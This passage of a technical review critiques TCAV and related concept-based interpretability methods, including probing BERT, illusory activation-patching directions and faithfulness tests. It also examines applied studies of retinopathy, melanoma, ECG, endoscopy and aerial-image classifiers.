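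| Parts of speech, 45 kinds | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |

BERT encodes where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not harm its performance. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a linear classifier could detect a property and how much removing it harmed performance. Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a concept can be encoded without being used.

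These results are for words that the model could see. When it had to guess a hidden word, as it does in training, its accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered this to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing information at random lowered it by less than half a point. So the model may use phrase boundaries slightly in the task it learned. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that it may have used them at an earlier layer, in which case removing them at the end would be too late to affect that use.

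Elazar and colleagues did not test TCAV. Their experiment undermines the inference that a concept matters because its CAV is accurate, but careful users of TCAV don't make that inference anyway. The experiment does give a reason for caution about single directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 22 directions to prevent the ends of phrases from being decoded, and a CAV is only one direction. The network's sensitivity along one of them needn't match its response to the rest.

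The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers might still recover the property nonlinearly. It may also remove other properties that are correlated with the intended one. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final part. For the 45 parts of speech, word accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%. This shows that the labels are enough to repair the damage, but, as they acknowledge, the method may still have removed something else.

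### Directions that work only when someone activates them

A change in the output after an intervention doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can create an effect that ordinary inputs never produce.

Makelov and colleagues studied activation patching along a single direction, which takes the activation's component along that direction from one input and puts it into another. Suppose a layer has two activations, $c$ and $d$, and the output is $3d$. Prompts A and B differ in some feature, and $c$ is 1 for A and −1 for B, while $d$ is 0 for both. Makelov and colleagues call $c$ disconnected, because it carries the feature but doesn't affect the output, and $d$ dormant, because it could affect the output but is the same for both prompts.

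Now patch along the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Prompt A has an amount of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ and prompt B has $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to prompt B:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1) .$$

The patch raises the output from 0 to 3 by reading the feature from $c$ and using it to switch on $d$. Copying the whole layer from prompt A would give (1, 0) and an output of 0, so the increase doesn't show that $v$ carries a feature the network uses.

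The same thing happened in a language model that had to choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to have as large an effect as possible. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that patching along this direction in one component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole component increased it by only 8%.

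Such an effect may not be an illusion. The component might really contain two routes whose effects normally cancel, in which case patching one of them reveals something true. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their argument implies that such directions exist in very many layers. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a reply by Wu and colleagues that the effects can still be meaningful. The paper also points out that patching another direction, which Makelov and colleagues validated as faithful, had a larger effect than patching its whole component. A larger effect than the whole component's is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove an illusion.

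Makelov and colleagues did not test TCAV, but their example applies to it. The gradient is (0, 3), and a correct CAV from prompts like B to prompts like A is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is zero. If noise tilts the CAV slightly towards $d$, the score becomes 1 but the mean stays small, as with the CAV for red that was half a degree off. Along $v$, the sensitivity is 2.1, and neither the score nor the mean would reveal a problem. Nothing in the computation of a CAV favours a direction like $v$, because CAVs come from labelled examples and not from a search for large effects. The watermark problem, however, arises without any search, because the watermark is a dormant direction in the zebra photographs and the analyst's own concept examples activate it.

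### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja take a different approach, leaving both the input and the activations unchanged. They argue that one should be able to calculate the model's output from a faithful explanation. They distrust tests that delete a concept and look for a drop in performance, because the altered activations may be unlike any that real inputs produce and because it is often unclear what deletion means. For instance, setting a concept's amount to zero removes it only if inputs without the concept have an amount of zero. If plain horses have an amount of 2 along the CAV for stripes and zebras have 5, setting a zebra's amount to 0 gives it less of the concept than a plain horse has.

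Their measure multiplies the amount of each concept in an input by the importance that the explanation gives it, adds up the products for each class to rebuild the model's output, and compares the result with the real output. As a check, they randomised the importances in an otherwise perfect explanation. The rebuilt output still had the right top class for 97.5% of the images, but about 86% of the probability was on the wrong classes. Getting the top class right is therefore a weak test of an explanation.

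They applied the measure to seven methods that find concepts without labelled examples, and concluded that none was faithful. On a task with photographs of objects, even the best method put about 20% of the probability on the wrong classes, and the worst put 93%. Each method could use only five concepts per class. TCAV wasn't among the seven, so the results aren't direct evidence about it.

TCAV scores couldn't pass such a test, because they contain no amounts and no sizes. Sensitivities do better. At a layer where the logit is $w \cdot a$ plus a constant, and for CAVs $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of length one that are all perpendicular to each other and together span the whole layer,

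$$w \cdot a = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot v_i)\,(v_i \cdot a) .$$

The first factor in each product is the sensitivity to a concept, and the second is the amount of that concept in the input. The products sum exactly to the logit. For $2a + 3b$ with $b = 0$, the products are $2a$ and 0, so the absent watermark correctly contributes nothing.

A user's list of concepts usually doesn't meet these conditions. CAVs for related concepts overlap, so adding up their products would count the shared part more than once. Ten concepts also cover at most ten of the 2,048 dimensions in a layer like ResNet-50's average-pooling layer, and the logit may depend mostly on the rest.

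## What researchers have concluded from the score in practice

Most people run TCAV on a network trained on real data, with no planted feature to check the score against, so they have to judge it by whatever else they know about the network.

### Zebras, dumbbells and aprons

The best-known results come from the original paper, whose conference version appeared in 2018 and in which Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks that classify photographs. They found that "striped" was the most important texture for "zebra", that "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, and that "female" was highly relevant to "apron".

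The zebra result suggests that a small step towards stripes, rather than dots or zigzags, raises the zebra logit for most zebra photographs. This matches common sense, but that agreement isn't evidence about how the network works. The network might still recognise a zebra without stripes by its shape, and only testing it on a photograph with the stripes edited out could settle that.

Other researchers found further evidence for the dumbbell result using DeepDream, a technique that alters an image step by step to increase a chosen neuron's activation. Their picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. DeepDream doesn't use concept examples, so a poor choice of arm pictures can't explain why the two results agree. But both methods identify changes that raise the network's response, so neither shows that the network would fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on a rack.

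For aprons, Kim and colleagues cite no such support. They say such results confirmed their suspicion that the networks were sensitive to gender and race. "Sensitive" is accurate, but a claim of bias needs more evidence, such as the network recognising aprons less reliably on men. The CAV for "female" may also reflect clothing as well as gender. When Kim and colleagues sorted striped pictures by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so that CAV had evidently picked up business clothing. Schrouff and colleagues later found that race and gender had high TCAV scores for "basketball" but negligible integrated sensitivities, which is another reason for caution.

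Kim and colleagues also report that the signal for race in the class "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output. Part of this increase could result from the algebra of the final layers. Only pooling and a weighted sum follow GoogLeNet's last block, so even a weak effect on the logit can give a score of 1 there.

### The diabetic retinopathy model

The paper's medical example is a network that uses photographs of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative disease, in which new blood vessels grow). Doctors grade the disease by looking for particular signs, and Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts.

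At grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that grade. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists them as scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina or into the eye's interior, and new vessels or fibrous tissue. The score was low for the non-diagnostic concept, venous beading (an irregular widening of the veins).

At grade 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are the expected sign. It was also high for HMA, probably short for haemorrhages and microaneurysms, a concept that is more common at grade 2. The network often predicted grade 2 for eyes whose true grade was 1. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1. Kim and colleagues concluded that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix a model's errors.

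A high score means that a little more HMA raises the logit for grade 1, which by itself makes the network more likely to answer "grade 1". HMA can cause the error only if it raises the logit for grade 2 by more.

Suppose that, without HMA, an eye has a logit of 2 for grade 1 and 1 for grade 2. The next table shows what happens if HMA adds different amounts to the two logits.

| HMA adds to grade 1 | HMA adds to grade 2 | Final logits | Prediction | Sign of the sensitivity for grade 1 |
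|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 and 4 | Grade 2 (wrong) | Positive |
| 3 | 1 | 5 and 2 | Grade 1 (right) | Positive |
| 0 | 3 | 2 and 4 | Grade 2 (wrong) | Zero |

HMA causes the error in the first row and helps to prevent it in the second, but both rows would give the same high score. The third row shows the first after the doctor's remedy, which removes HMA's effect on grade 1. This makes the error worse. If these were the only two grades, the probability of grade 2 would rise from 73% to 88%. Correcting the error requires reducing HMA's effect on the logit for *grade 2* instead.

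The result does show a departure from medical practice. A doctor would count HMA against grade 1, while the network's logit for grade 1 apparently rises with it. That is a good reason to investigate, for example by computing the slope of the grade 2 logit minus the grade 1 logit, separately for the grade 1 eyes the network graded correctly and those it graded incorrectly. Neighbouring grades are also easy to confuse, so the network might make this error regardless of how it uses HMA.

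The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* slightly overstates the example when it says that incorrectly identified concepts "provide a means to fix model errors". Kim and colleagues suggested this as a possibility and didn't report fixing any errors.

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, also studied the disease, using public data. They trained a DenseNet-121, computed scores for six signs on 50 images per grade, and repeated each test with 20 comparison sets. Most of the high scores matched the medical guidelines. The exception was IRMA (abnormal small vessels within the retina), which is mainly a sign of grade 3 but had the highest score at grade 2.

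Storås and Sundgaard's network often predicted grade 2 for grade 3 eyes, and they suggest that the IRMA score partly explains this. The score's direction fits that explanation, since IRMA raises the grade 2 logit. But IRMA also had a high score at grade 3, so the explanation again depends on which logit it raises more. Storås and Sundgaard also looked through the data and found that several grade 2 images contained IRMA, which supports their explanation because the network could have learned the association from those images.

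They also trained a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts the six signs and then grades the eye from those predictions alone. This makes it possible to correct a sign and see whether the grade changes. Correcting the signs in misclassified images raised the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each grade) from 56.0% to 69.4%. This is direct evidence that the signs affect the grade, but only for a network built this way.

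### Plausible scores for melanoma

Nicolson and colleagues used their melanoma network to show how an analyst might check scores before trusting them. They further trained a ResNet-50 on a public collection of skin photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning it had a 91% chance of ranking a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion. Their concepts were 12 expert-labelled clinical signs and three possible confounders that they labelled themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Each concept had 70 images and 30 CAVs.

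The CAVs for the confounders were 80 to 90% accurate, compared with at most 75% for the clinical signs.

Nicolson and colleagues rejected the conclusion that the network judges lesions much as a dermatologist does, even though irregular and atypical signs had high scores for "malignant". Their reason was that, as described earlier, the clinical CAVs trained with random comparison examples were inaccurate, and those trained with examples that lacked the sign seemed entangled. The confounders were often not significant, which could suggest that the network ignores rulers.

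The scores hardly differed between the two sets of CAVs, possibly because lesions with irregular signs are more often melanomas. The concept examples would then contain more melanomas than the comparison examples, and any CAV trained on them would point partly towards "looks malignant". The score for "malignant" would almost always be high, whichever irregular sign the examples showed. Balancing the diagnoses across the concept and comparison examples would test this.

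The first, insignificant results for the confounders weren't reliable either, because they were partly a product of the example pictures. Nicolson and colleagues mapped how much weight each CAV put on different parts of the picture. The CAV for dark borders put most of its weight at the top, which suggested that the example pictures were lopsided. After they randomly flipped the examples, the CAVs became more accurate and the confounders were significant at more layers. The new scores gave weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners, while rulers had contradictory scores at two layers, as mentioned earlier.

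TCAV results can change when a network is retrained from a different random start. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained melanoma classifiers from different random starts and compared their concept profiles, the lists of TCAV scores minus the average for random directions. The average correlation between profiles was 0.32 for networks of the same design and 0.07 for different classifiers. They also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, so that it couldn't learn what melanoma looks like. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the median for the real classifiers. It was 65% at the middle layers alone, so the all-or-nothing scores at the last layers only partly explain why the effect was so large.

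For comparison, Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with a setting for each clinical sign. Turning up pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the main dataset, by 3.12 on average. Unlike a TCAV score, this average measures the size of an effect. But the effect can't be attributed to pigmentation alone, because the same setting increased another sign, a blue-whitish veil, by more than twice as much, as measured by a separate network. Networks trained on shuffled labels also responded to the setting, though only about a quarter as strongly after adjustment for the spread of each network's logits.

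### Income and greenery from the air

In *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024) used TCAV outside medicine, on networks they trained to predict household income in Paris and a liveability index in 13 Dutch cities from aerial and satellite-style images. Their seven concepts were types of land cover, such as water, vegetation and dense housing.

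They replaced plain gradients with integrated gradients, using a black image as the baseline. They reasoned that a plain gradient describes the model's behavior only near one input and may draw attention to irrelevant features. They defined the TCAV score as the usual fraction but based their findings on plots of each image's sensitivity.

Sensitivity to vegetation was low in poorer areas and highest in rich ones, and liveability showed a similar pattern. Obadic and colleagues conclude that adding vegetation to a high-income area raises the income the model predicts for it. They suggest that rich urban neighbourhoods have good amenities but often lack nature.

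The method may have produced some of this trend. Integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the input's distance from the baseline, so inputs far from the baseline get larger values even if the slopes are identical.

| Area | Activations | Predicted income | Plain sensitivity | Integrated gradients times CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Richer | (3, 3) | 6 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

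A step of length 1 along the CAV raises both predictions by 1.4, although the last column suggests that vegetation matters three times as much in the richer area. This equal increase applies directly if the sensitivities come from the average-pooling layer, because only a linear layer follows it. Obadic and colleagues measured the accuracy of their CAVs at that layer. At earlier layers, the slopes could also differ between areas.

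The plots also don't show how large the effects are. Obadic and colleagues rescale the positive and negative values separately, so the largest positive value becomes 1 and the largest negative value becomes −1, even if one was originally a hundred times the other in magnitude.

Their other evidence is that images of high-income areas tended to be most similar to the vegetation CAV. This suggests that the network associates greenery with wealth, which is a weaker claim than saying what effect adding greenery has. To test the stronger claim, one could paint trees into images of rich and poor streets and compare the changes in predicted income. Even then, the result would show how the model responds to trees, not how trees affect a neighbourhood. The model accounts for 65% of the variation in income and 49% of the variation in liveability on test images.

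### Heart traces and bowel images

In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) evaluated medical software that detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They tested nine ECG findings at four layers. Left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the left side of the heart, had a score of 0.984 at the first layer, with a 95% interval from 0.978 to 0.990.

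They describe this as a strong influence and take the scores as evidence that the software's reasoning is clinically plausible. The narrow interval means the fraction is precise. But the score supports only the claim that the effect's direction is consistent and medically sensible, not that the effect is strong.

Lee and colleagues also used a baseline that may depend on the scores they compared it with. They compared each finding with a "random" concept made of ECGs without the nine findings, and report that the random concept had little importance in the first and last blocks. They used Captum, which scores both sides of a comparison by reversing the CAV. If the random scores came from these same comparisons, a high score for the finding guarantees a low one for the random concept. CAVs trained to separate two random sets would be a better baseline.

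*ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) presents a toolkit for explaining ECG models and tries it on a detector of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The concept "atrial fibrillation" scored well above 0.5 at every layer, and the paper concludes that the model consistently relies on features of the condition. That conclusion is almost circular, because the concept is the class itself. Any working detector should respond to examples of what it detects, so the score doesn't show which features the model relies on.

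The toolkit's other methods are more informative here. Four of six saliency methods highlighted the P wave, a small bump in the trace that is often missing in atrial fibrillation. Jang and Jo also used a generator to weaken the P wave and make the rhythm irregular in a normal ECG, which raised the predicted probability from 0.0005 to 0.7712. This is only one ECG, and the generator may have changed other things too, but it shows that a specific change had a large effect.

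The clearest conflict between a score and other evidence comes from images of the digestive tract. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-152 to label images "normal" or "abnormal". In all 20 runs, the concept "polyp" scored 1 for "abnormal" and 0 for "normal". The concept "instrument" was not significant, which seemed right because instruments appear in both kinds of image.

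Storås and colleagues explain the polyp scores by noting that every abnormal test image contained a polyp and no normal one did. But they tested only the last convolutional layer, and the part of the network above it is affine, so images of healthy bowels would have given the same result. The scores do show that the polyp CAV had the same sign in all 20 runs.

A different explanation method had suggested that the network associated instruments with "normal", so Storås and colleagues pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, and accuracy on normal images rose from 0.949 to 0.967. The network's output depended on the pasted instruments, although the TCAV results had not been significant. Instruments covering the abnormality could have caused some of the drop, but not the small rise for normal images.

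Storås and colleagues suggest that a poorly estimated direction could explain the failure. The concept may also have been too broad, since they found that instruments marked with the number 20 were associated with "abnormal". If some instruments count for a class and others against it, the sign for "instrument" will depend on which ones are in the examples.

They also showed the explanations to five gastroenterologists. Three had a positive impression of the TCAV scores, and one thought they were useful for checking whether a model attends to the right patterns. In this case, the scores would have given that doctor false reassurance about instruments.

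### What the studies report

The table shows which of three basic checks each study reports for its concepts.

| Study | Size of effects | Baseline from random directions | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, photographs | No | No, a fixed 0.5 | Several |
| Storås and Sundgaard, retina | No | None described | One |
| Nicolson and colleagues, melanoma | No | Yes | Several |
| Rahman and colleagues, melanoma | Yes, from generated images | Yes | Two |
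| Obadic and colleagues, aerial images | Only after rescaling | None described | One per plot |
| Lee and colleagues, ECG | No | A "random" concept without the findings | Four |
| Jang and Jo, ECG | No | No, a fixed 0.5 | Several |
| Storås and colleagues, digestive tract | No | None described | One |

Nicolson and colleagues reviewed earlier computer vision papers that use CAVs and named nine that could have benefited from checking for entanglement. Six of the nine could also have benefited from checking whether their results agreed across layers.

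Recent guidance in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) mentions some of these problems, warning that the choice of layer, the quality of the examples and overlapping concepts can all distort the scores. It also lists support for "causal probing" as one of TCAV's strengths, but the pasted instruments show why a causal claim also requires changing the input.

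Reporting the size of the effects would take the least extra work, because the software already computes every sensitivity before counting the signs. The mean and the spread can be calculated from those values without running the network again.
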